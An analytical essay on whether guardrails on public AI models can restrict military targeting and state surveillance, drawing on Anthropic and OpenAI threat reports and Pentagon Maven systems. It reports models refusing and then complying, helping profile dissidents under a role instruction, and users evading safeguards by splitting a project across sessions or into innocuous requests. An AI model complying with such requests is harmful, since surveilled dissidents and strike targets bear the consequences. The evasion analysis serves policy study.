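# Can guardrails on public AI models restrict military targeting and state surveillance?

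## What guardrails on public models are, and what they are asked to prevent

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can translate a letter, summarise a thousand documents or write software. Governments use such models for war and policing as well as for paperwork. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. People linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran have used it to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Guardrails are the limits developers set on what their models will do and what customers may do with them, whether through training, filtering, monitoring or written rules. Public models are those that anyone can use through a company's app or developer interface, on the company's standard terms.

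One argument that guardrails cannot restrict military targeting and state surveillance is that a state that wants a capable model will get one anyway. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026, when the company was insisting on limits on military use, that his department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to an undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some of Anthropic's own evidence also supports this argument. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models anyone can download were close enough behind the best ones "that the gap should not be mistaken for safety". Hegseth and Anthropic both had an interest in these claims, since Hegseth was bargaining and Anthropic sells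 models that compete with the free ones.

The other argument is that the tools are too faulty to be dangerous. In Anthropic's simulations, the best model wrote drone software that hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but no model's software could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged or taking evasive action. Critics reply that faulty tools still do harm, since the police may still visit a person whom a program wrongly flags as a dissident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also treated unreliability as a reason for restriction. He told the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the contract should therefore rule it out. Unreliability can thus count for or against a restriction, depending a good deal on whether mistakes harm the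 user or the target.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. It hardly matters that states can get the tools elsewhere if the tools are useless, and states that go to such trouble to get them presumably see some use in them.

### Why purpose is hard to read

General-purpose models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, and these patterns carry over to tasks nobody trained the models for. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that this generality lowers the cost of moving a model from civilian to military work. A language model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, and one that helps with medical diagnosis can help with battlefield triage. Capabilities like these are called dual-use because they have both civilian and military, or repressive, applications.

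The central difficulty for guardrails is that the dangerous skill is mostly the same skill that paying customers want, so a developer cannot just remove it. Fraud investigators and secret police both have reasons to match two social media accounts to one person. Software that steers a drone through wind works whatever the drone is carrying. Whether a request is permitted often depends on who is asking and what they will do next. The request may not include either fact, so each kind of guardrail has to rely on whatever clues are available to it.

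### Four layers of guardrail

The first layer of guardrails is training, in which developers teach a model to decline certain requests. A refusal depends on the information available to the model, usually the current conversation and any files the user has supplied. Training therefore works well against people who state their purpose, but less well against those who hide it or split the job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once he spread the work over smaller sessions. One advantage of training over every other layer is that its effects are stored in the model's parameters, so they are copied along with the model.

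Classifiers are separate programs that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse and may block them. They run alongside the model on the company's systems, so the company can add one for a newly discovered problem without retraining the model. Anthropic added classifiers for weapons development after finding that customers were using Claude for it. Its testers acknowledge that these classifiers "will be imperfect" because the same engineering has both civilian and military uses. A classifier strict enough to stop people building rocket weapons may also block some legitimate drone engineers.

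Through account monitoring, company staff and their software can compare many sessions, link related accounts and recognise a project that no single prompt would reveal. They can then ban the accounts, but by that time the user may already have got the help they needed. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design an interception platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, which ended his design work with Claude, but the company acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform, which ran in Mali on a local model.

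The last layer is the usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids developing or operating weapons software, including software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids tracking people without their consent, with battlefield management and predictive policing among the examples, and building tools for such surveillance. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), draws on the weapons and surveillance misuse the company observed over the previous year. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, rule out weapons development, procurement and use, as well as any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved.

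A policy doesn't detect or block anything by itself. It gives the company grounds for a ban, and the people who build classifiers use it to decide what to look for. It also has some influence on customers with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but probably little on an intelligence service that has already decided to lie about who it is. Anthropic may write looser restrictions into a government contract, and OpenAI grants governments exceptions case by case.

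### Five routes to a model

A state that wants a model has at least five ways to get one, and the layers thin out along them.

A state can get access to an AI model through an ordinary account, opened by an official or someone working for one. It can also sign up for a government edition, which is a separate version or contract for state users with different guardrails, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic offers to national security customers. The state can buy a contractor's product with a model inside. Hickey's examples are Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, products from two defence suppliers that were both being tested for battlefield assessment and planning by 2024. The state can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own computers, or train a model itself if it has enough chips, data and engineers.

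| Route | Refusals from training | Classifiers | Account monitoring and bans | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Yes | Yes, and they can block | Yes | Yes, on standard terms |
| Government edition | Yes, but tailored to the customer | Varies; on Claude Gov they score prompts but cannot block | Little or none on classified systems | Yes, by contract, usually looser |
| Contractor's product | Yes, while the product runs on the model | Depends on the edition inside | The developer may see the contractor but not the agency behind it | Yes, for contractor and end user, on the terms of the edition inside |
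| Open-weight model | Yes, until the user trains them away | Only if the user installs them | None | A licence at most, with little means of enforcement |
| State's own model | Only what the state wants | Only what the state wants | None from outside | None |

Only the ordinary account has all four layers at full strength. The states with the largest armies and security services are also the ones best able to use the options in the other rows, which is the best evidence for the view that guardrails on public models address the wrong problem. Amodei himself has written that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's army and Ministry of State Security, and no company's guardrail would apply to that model.

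The rows overlap, though. The Malian consultant designed his platform through an ordinary account, and the intelligence service then ran it on a local model. Anthropic found that a China-based developer of software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model on his own network. Both men could already run a model that no company supervised, but they still used a supervised one, presumably because it was better at some of the work. A guardrail on a public model can therefore affect a system that later runs elsewhere, but only if it acts while the system is being built.

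### Uses that people confuse

Arguments about military AI often conflate decision support with autonomous weapons. Decision support is software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The limits in government contracts mostly concern autonomous weapons. For instance, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* excludes using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. That exclusion does not cover a model that draws up a list of suggested targets for an officer to sign. OpenAI's principles for national security work do not rule out all targeting uses, but they call for closer scrutiny when a system automates substantial parts of the process. They also concede that human reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it, in which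 case a recommendation differs little from a decision.

The public rules are much broader. Anthropic's standard policy bans targeting software and battlefield management whether or not an officer gives final approval. The claims that Anthropic bans military targeting and that it objects only to autonomous weapons may both be correct, because they may refer to different customers.

Surveillance is similarly split between foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance. Mass surveillance means monitoring all or a large part of a population without individual suspicion. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work but objects to domestic mass surveillance, and its restriction for the Pentagon protects Americans but not people in other countries. OpenAI's principles define domestic mass surveillance as a government's mass surveillance of its own population or of other people within its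 jurisdiction, and they oppose collection that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". That wording might well allow a bulk programme that a legislature had authorised with some constraints. The standard terms for public models do not distinguish between foreign and domestic surveillance, and Anthropic's rules prohibit tracking someone without consent wherever the person lives.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an any-lawful-use clause in its contracts for AI services, letting the government use a model for anything the law permits. The case for such a clause is that elected governments and courts, not a software supplier, should draw the limits. Amodei objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a law may let officials read public posts and buy commercial data, which did limited damage when nobody could afford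 enough analysts to go through it all. AI can make that analysis nearly free without any change in the law. What counts as lawful also varies by country. The Malian platform was built to get around a requirement for court orders, so it looks unlawful even at home, but a security service whose government writes the rules to suit it can do a great deal of harm without breaking any.

### What "meaningfully restricted" could mean

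People who disagree about whether guardrails work are often using different tests. The strictest test is prevention, which a guardrail passes only if the state cannot carry out the targeting or surveillance at all. Because there are five routes to a model, a guardrail on one of them will almost never pass this test against a rich and determined state, so choosing the test largely settles the answer in advance. A guardrail has a better chance against a poor state or a small agency, which may have nobody who can make the other routes work.

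A guardrail might instead delay the use until the free models catch up. The length of the delay depends on the task. When Anthropic's testers asked models to work out where people lived from a week of their posts, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had a median error of about 26 km, against 20 km for the best Claude model. In the drone simulation, Kimi K3 hit the parked car on 15% of launches, against 80% for the best Claude model. On those figures, a state that had to use Kimi K3 would be only slightly worse at locating people but much worse at hitting targets with drones, for as long as the gap lasts.

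A guardrail might instead make the use more labor-intensive. Anthropic's testers argue that the labor surveillance requires, more than secrecy, has protected most people from intelligence services. The data for finding them is online or for sale, but there were too few analysts to go through it. One of the testers' typical case files ran to about 37,000 words, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. A Claude model finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. If a guardrail forces a security service back to human analysts for part of its work, the service will watch fewer people, but the gain is small if it can switch to a slightly worse model.

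Finally, a guardrail can make the use visible. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece together weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a company that runs the model can sometimes watch the software being written. But banning a customer to prevent further use also ends the company's view of what that customer does next. The company also sees the use before the public does. Malians could learn from Anthropic's report that someone had built a system to listen to their phones, but only after Anthropic had found the consultant and chosen to publish.

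## Naming the use: which parts of targeting and surveillance a model does

A guardrail on a language model can delay, slow or expose only the work that the model does. In military targeting, that work is mostly reading and writing. Other software finds and follows vehicles in drone video, and a limit on Claude or ChatGPT doesn't affect it. Watching a population involves far more reading and writing, so a language model can do more of the job and a guardrail can restrict more of it.

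### The targeting chain

The targeting chain, which soldiers call the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and checking the result. In *What is the kill chain*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence names six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing its exact coordinates and confirming its status. To "target" it, in this narrow sense, is to choose the means of attack.

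Finding targets starts with images and signals. Computer-vision models, trained on large sets of images to recognise objects, compare satellite photographs for unusual activity and mark vehicles in drone footage. The US military has used them in Iraq and Syria since December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which such a program detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Neither step needed a language model. According to the survivor, the vehicle was taking three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the US military rejected the survivor's claim.

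Language models process evidence that is in words. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, by the casualty-recording group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, follows a fictional man named Christo through an attack. Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI in the story. Christo's phone enters an area an army is watching and sends a text in a dialect the analyst cannot read, so a language model translates it. The army's software matches the SIM card to his name in telecoms records. Language models also translate his social media posts and classify them as friendly or hostile.

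Simpler statistical models do much of the remaining work. One checks his calls and online contacts for links to enemy personnel, and another gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for treating him as a fighter. Vision software traces his movements through hacked street cameras. Once the analyst confirms the score, the system writes an intelligence report for the commander.

Choosing the means of attack is largely a scheduling problem. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle in which US planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew and a refuelling plan. Staff have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which they struggle to keep consistent. The two analysts, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare allocating aircraft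 to the way FedEx and Amazon route deliveries. They think software could also draft the order that assigns a day's flights, and that language models could help staff read mission reports faster after a strike. Most of this is a proposal for air planning, but the army already has software that sends fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them.

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, described the whole chain in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as different types of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws. A model that does a small share of the work can therefore have a large influence on the outcome. In Christo's case, the words "launching soon" in the machine translation set off an emergency procedure, and the analyst gets three minutes to review everything else.

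### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for doing this work on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives an unusually full account, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

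The system puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other sources onto a single map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and people check the labels. A user who selects a target sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, ranked by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

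A language model lets users question all this material in ordinary sentences. Palantir supplies this through AIP, whose tools let users analyse uploaded documents, set up assistants and build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Some of the work is clerical, such as searching the rules on which intelligence the US may share with allies. Claude has been the model behind these tools, and according to news reports, it was used through Maven during the 2026 war with Iran.

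It is hard to establish how much speed the language model adds. CSIS reports an anonymous official's estimate of a fivefold increase, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision, which is weak evidence for such a large number. Maven's best-known figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a targeting team of about 20 matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure compares exercises with a war, and the exercises didn't involve Claude. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022 and CSIS to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Palantir and Anthropic only announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. So a guardrail that removed the language model from Maven would still leave the Pentagon with a very fast targeting system.

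Still, the system has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Janes reported that NATO acquired its own version in March 2025.

CSIS credits Maven with helping the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what it says was possible before. Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley and Mazol were promoting the system at a conference, and the totals do not measure how many of the targets were the right ones or separate the software's contribution from that of the available aircraft and bombs. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in the earlier campaigns in Iraq and Syria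 is still classified.

The software is also taking on more of the steps before a person decides. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes a tool built on AI agents, models that carry out several steps on their own. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir that parts of its platform can run automatically until a person only has to approve the target. Palantir says, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. All of this still counts as decision support, but the person is now deciding on a case that software has largely assembled.

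### Watching a population

Surveillance involves many of the same tasks as targeting, but it can start with data on everyone, without a particular site or suspect. Collecting the data comes first and needs little help from a language model, because phone networks, cameras and commercial data brokers supply it. Somebody then has to transcribe and translate it, work out which records belong to the same person, read it all, decide who deserves attention and write a report on that person.

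Language models can do part of every job that follows collection on that list, though often alongside a more specialised program. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) cites a case in which someone connected smart glasses to a commercial face-recognition service. The service found web pages showing a stranger's face, and a language model inferred the person's name, job and other details from those pages. Without the language model, the service could still have recognised the face, but a person would have had to read the pages.

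Faster reading also expands surveillance more than targeting, because a targeting cell still needs aircraft, ammunition and crews, while a surveillance office can just open more files. The office produces a list of names, and the consequences for the people on it, perhaps a police visit or the loss of a job, require no technology.

A language model can also help build the software that joins these jobs together, as Claude did for the consultant in Mali.

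### One project in six requests

Suppose a security ministry wants to know which teachers might lead a strike. It has the state payroll and a collection of public posts. An official sends a public model six requests over several days.

| Request | Who else asks for this | What the ministry gets |
|---|---|---|
| Translate these posts | A newspaper covering a foreign debate | Posts its officials can read |
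| Merge two lists and remove duplicates | A shop tidying its customer records | Online accounts joined to payroll names |
| Sort comments by topic and tone | A company reading customer feedback | Critics separated from supporters |
| Show whose posts get the most replies | An advertiser looking for popular reviewers | The teachers others listen to |
| Rank the rows by a formula supplied by the user | A sales team ordering its leads | Likely organisers at the top |
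| Turn each row into a one-page profile | A conference preparing notes on its speakers | A file for the local police |

A classifier that scores the fifth request has only a table and a formula as input. If a sales team would be just as likely to send the same words with the same kind of table, reading the request doesn't change the probability that it serves surveillance. A better classifier doesn't help, because the missing information is not in the text. If, for illustration, one such request in 10,000 serves surveillance, blocking them all would turn away 9,999 legitimate customers for each official stopped, which no company is going to do.

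In practice, officials are less careful than this. A column headed "political reliability" reveals much about what the data is for, and a filter may well catch it, but an official can rename the column in a few seconds.

The company would need to know who is asking, whose data it is, and what will happen next. A union studying its own members' posts and a ministry studying the same posts may send identical tables. It also matters whether the teachers gave their details for this purpose, and whether the people ranked highest will be sent a newsletter or arrested. Account monitoring may reveal who is asking and whose data it is, since it covers all six requests, but the company can't see what happens next unless the official mentions it. An official who uses several accounts, or does two of the six jobs on a downloaded model, also leaves gaps in the company's combined record.

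If the project is split, someone has to plan the pieces and carry the results from one to the next. Handing the whole project to an AI agent would save that work, but it would also give one model all six jobs, which makes the purpose much easier to recognise. A guardrail that cannot stop the split version might still prevent the ministry from using an agent for the whole project.

Hickey analysed a similar problem between states in *The GPT Dilemma*, which he wrote while at OpenAI. His central term, distinguishability, means how easily an outsider can tell a civilian use of a technology from a military one. The purpose of weapons hardware is fairly easy to judge. In Hickey's example, Vladimir Putin supported a US deployment of the Aegis missile-defence system in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. The system's physical limits made the American claim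 that it was aimed at Iran more believable. A general-purpose model has few such limits, so a government that adopts one reveals very little about its intentions.

Hickey was worried that governments would misread each other and accidentally start a conflict. A company's filter faces much the same problem as a rival government, because it also has to infer purpose from outside with only part of the evidence. Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models. That may be right for targeting, which eventually involves a missile or drone that inspectors can count, but surveillance has no equivalent object.

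### Why chemical and biological weapons are easier to filter

A request for ways to make a pathogen spread more easily contains most of the information a filter needs to flag it. Few ordinary customers ask for this, so a developer loses little business by refusing. Hickey suggests that vetted researchers who need the answers could use less restricted versions. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and carry out difficult physical work, which is a second barrier outside the model.

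A refusal can deny a small group knowledge it may lack about making a biological weapon. The ministry in the example already knows how to read posts and rank names, but has too few people to do the reading. Refusing it withholds labor, and any competent model can make up the shortage.

Regulators could also use biology's narrower subject matter. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Such a rule is possible because biological sequences are a recognisable type of data. A similar rule for surveillance is hard to imagine, because the data consists of messages, addresses and photographs.

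Hickey acknowledges that necessary and risky biological research can be hard to tell apart. A patient attacker could split up a biological project as well, but some of the pieces would still look like biology, which narrows the search considerably.

### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, think this difference has distorted policy. They argue that governments focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and neglected how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, finding targets and reconnaissance. That focus led to computing thresholds and limits on releasing model weights, the trained parameters. They point out that almost no model in 2024 crossed the threshold, so current military uses escaped the reporting rules.

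*Large Language Models and International Security* (2024), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), is an example of the habit they object to. It lists intelligence among "defence applications" and puts biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation under "malicious use cases". The complaint is somewhat weaker now than in 2024, at least against the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules that cover weapons and surveillance.

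Khlaaf and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that commercial models connect ordinary personal data to target lists, and that an adversary could exploit the connection. Developers train these models on text and images that include details of people's lives, some scraped from the web and some bought from brokers. Attackers can extract parts of that training data just by questioning a model, without access to its weights, and methods for making a model forget a record can make the record easier to reconstruct. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and extending the restrictions on selling such data to the models trained on it. They also say it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether.

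Their evidence of harm does not fit their remedy very well. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, systems that the Israeli military used to generate targets in Gaza. As they acknowledge, neither is a foundation model, their term for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. If anything, Gospel and Lavender show that an army can produce target lists without a commercial model, which supports the view that guardrails on such models are irrelevant. Their evidence for military use of foundation models came largely from sales pitches, including a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. Claude's reported use in Maven, which emerged later, is a much better example.

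Removing personal data from training would not have helped Christo, because the army took his call records from the phone company and his movements from hacked cameras, and entered them into its software when it ran a query. The ministry in the six-request example already had the payroll. A model trained without any real names could still summarise a file full of them. The proposal would protect people about whom a hostile service knows only what a commercial model has memorised, who are probably few compared with those already in government databases.

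The case for separating military from commercial models is stronger. One argument is security, since an enemy could plant corrupted material on the public web for developers to train on. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Another follows from Hickey's analysis, in which civilian and military uses become easier to tell apart as deployed systems become more specialised. If armed forces used only their own models, a company could treat a plainly military request on its public model as a breach without checking whether the customer had an exemption.

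The practical obstacle is computing power. Mazol told the September conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that a shortage of secure computing was one of its biggest challenges. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that an exclusively military model would still be inaccurate and that attackers could extract data from its answers.

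Separation also may not restrain the military much, since no company's terms bind a model that the military builds for itself. Separation might keep public models out of war without giving the people armies target any more protection.

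## Checking ordinary accounts: what refusals and bans have caught

Guardrails have their best chance of working on ordinary accounts. Most public evidence of how well they work there against states comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe users they have banned. OpenAI alone had reported more than 40 networks of such users by October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). They included scammers, hackers and a few people who seemed to work for state security services.

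### OpenAI's "Peer Review" case

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who were helping to build and sell a tool for monitoring foreign social media. OpenAI named the group "Peer Review". The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, apparently by hand, during mainland Chinese business hours.

Some of their work was research that people used to do with a search engine, such as looking up American think tanks and Australian politicians. They also had ChatGPT translate screenshots of English documents, including announcements of protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-west China. They had it write comments about Chinese dissident groups, though OpenAI could not find these posted online. One of their main activities was writing sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion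 AI Assistant".

According to the pitches, the Assistant collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and searched them for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and sellers of surveillance software have a reason to exaggerate who uses it.

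Another account in the group was used to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, running on the user's own machine. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models. The users had ChatGPT help write and sell the software, but the surveillance was supposed to run on a model OpenAI didn't control.

OpenAI doesn't report that ChatGPT refused any of these requests. Code that sorts social media posts looks like ordinary programming, and anyone might want a protest notice translated. The combination of requests revealed what the users were doing, so the safeguard that worked was account monitoring. OpenAI then had grounds to ban them because its usage policy prohibited communications surveillance and the unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments. OpenAI explains how it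 linked the accounts to China but not what first drew its attention to them, so it is hard to tell whether it would have noticed a more careful user.

The ban took away the group's help with translation, copywriting and debugging. If the code already worked, the tool could still run without that help. OpenAI does not know whether or where anyone deployed the tool.

### Proposals for surveillance systems

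OpenAI's October 2025 cases were at an even earlier stage. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, TikTok, Reddit and other sites for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a class the proposal did not define.

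OpenAI banned both users but could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either system. It had not seen the first user do any monitoring through ChatGPT, and the second had asked only for a proposal. These bans probably stopped very little, since an official without ChatGPT can still write a proposal, though perhaps less fluently.

Other users in the same report asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which did not include the funders or the organisers. The models may not have had access to anything more, so this result does not show that a guardrail worked.

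In a case from June 2026, ChatGPT partly helped with a surveillance request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The users also asked about petitioners, protests and crowd movements in Shanghai, and their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

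### When the model does the analysis

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more troubling because several users had Claude do the surveillance itself. A Chinese religious affairs unit that used to need many teams of analysts is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The cases below are the closest to state surveillance and military targeting, apart from the Malian interception platform.

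| User, as Anthropic identified them | What they wanted | What Claude did | How far the work had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese police academy student | A report for suppressing unrest | Refused, then complied when the user asked again | Guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria | Profiled candidates and wrote messages in Syrian Arabic, but declined to help with covert interrogation | Live conversations with targets |
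| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Tools for identifying and profiling Iranians | Refused explicit profiling requests but helped with many of the tools | A malicious browser extension in use, and 39 opposition accounts picked out from 155,216 tweets |
| S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company | Profiles of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sorted posts by the writer's location, social group and politics | A pilot |
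| An Iran-linked user | Targeting recommendations against US naval forces | Helped write a program to track ships from public data | Targeting handbooks, with a list of US personnel taken from photo captions |
| A Chinese military researcher | Software for choosing which air defences to attack first | Helped build about 16 modules | Twelve versions, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario |
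| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Blocked many requests but not all | A test flight that appears to have failed |

Claude refused mostly where the wording of a request made the harm plain. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also refused the Iranian units much more often when they asked for profiles than when they asked for software, which fits the example of the security ministry's six requests.

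Yet some users stated their purpose and still got help. A Chinese contractor told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government, and Claude scored news articles by political sensitivity and drafted briefings on dissidents. A local state security bureau put a similar instruction into a manual for its staff. Claude also gathered details of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver for the bureau, including its meeting point and route. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and that in one case Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

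A classifier doesn't need to infer much from a prompt like that, so these failures look fixable. Better training or a stricter filter could catch the bureau's current manual, though the next edition would presumably omit the line about serving the state. But each omission removes some context that helps the model do the task, and not every local police office will be good at disguising its work.

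It is mostly unclear how Anthropic found these users. One member of the religious affairs group had told Claude about working as an information security officer for the Chinese state, which must have made detection easier. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a propagandist in Kenya, and Meta has passed leads to OpenAI. A user who moves from one American company to another may therefore still be detected, at least if the companies recognise the same person.

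### Who gets into the reports

Threat reports can only include users whom a company noticed, and companies publish only some of those cases, so the reports don't provide enough data to calculate a success rate. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. OpenAI called its October 2025 cases a limited snapshot of individual users rather than evidence that Chinese institutions had adopted ChatGPT. Neither company can know how many state users it missed. Each could at least estimate the share of surveillance requests that its models refuse, but neither publishes that figure.

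The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other suppliers to avoid monitoring. The users in these reports are therefore likely to be less careful than average. Anthropic also found almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept such users out, or the users who got past them may also have escaped notice.

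Nearly all the named users come from countries hostile to the United States. Of the ten surveillance cases in Anthropic's report, four involve China, four involve Iran, and the other two involve Mali and S2T. The six weapons cases are in China, Russia and Yemen. OpenAI later announced bans on Russian accounts in August 2026 (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026) and on Russian and Iranian accounts in October (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

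American and European agencies are absent from the reports, and part of the explanation is innocent. Both companies block access from China and Russia, so a user there breaks the rules just by logging in and usually has to hide behind a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. This gives investigators an extra clue that they don't have when a police officer in Ohio or Lyon uploads protesters' posts from an ordinary account. An American intelligence agency can sign a contract for a government edition instead of using a public account. But the companies also sell to the US government, and naming one of its agencies in a report would be awkward. The absence of American and European agencies is therefore very weak evidence that their staff don't use public models in this way.

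The pattern has exceptions, since Anthropic does sometimes publish findings that embarrass friendly governments. It linked a propaganda operation "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, who had 18 members of the European Parliament profiled.

The companies also have something to gain from what they publish. OpenAI presents its reports as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian states. Its June 2026 report covered Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which OpenAI needs, and accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. OpenAI acknowledged that hardly anyone engaged with the posts. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, which promoted its February 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that anyone still measuring Chinese influence operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point". That may be partly true, but a company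 whose cases drew very few likes and retweets would also benefit if people believed it.

Some attributions are stronger than others. Someone in Singapore or Taiwan, which share China's time zone, could also have written prompts in Chinese during Chinese office hours, but the "Peer Review" sales pitches make China much more plausible. Anthropic has only low confidence that the person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor rather than a state security officer. Outsiders can rarely check these attributions because the prompts are private. They have slightly more evidence in the S2T case because the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a leaked brochure.

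### Work that stopped and work that moved

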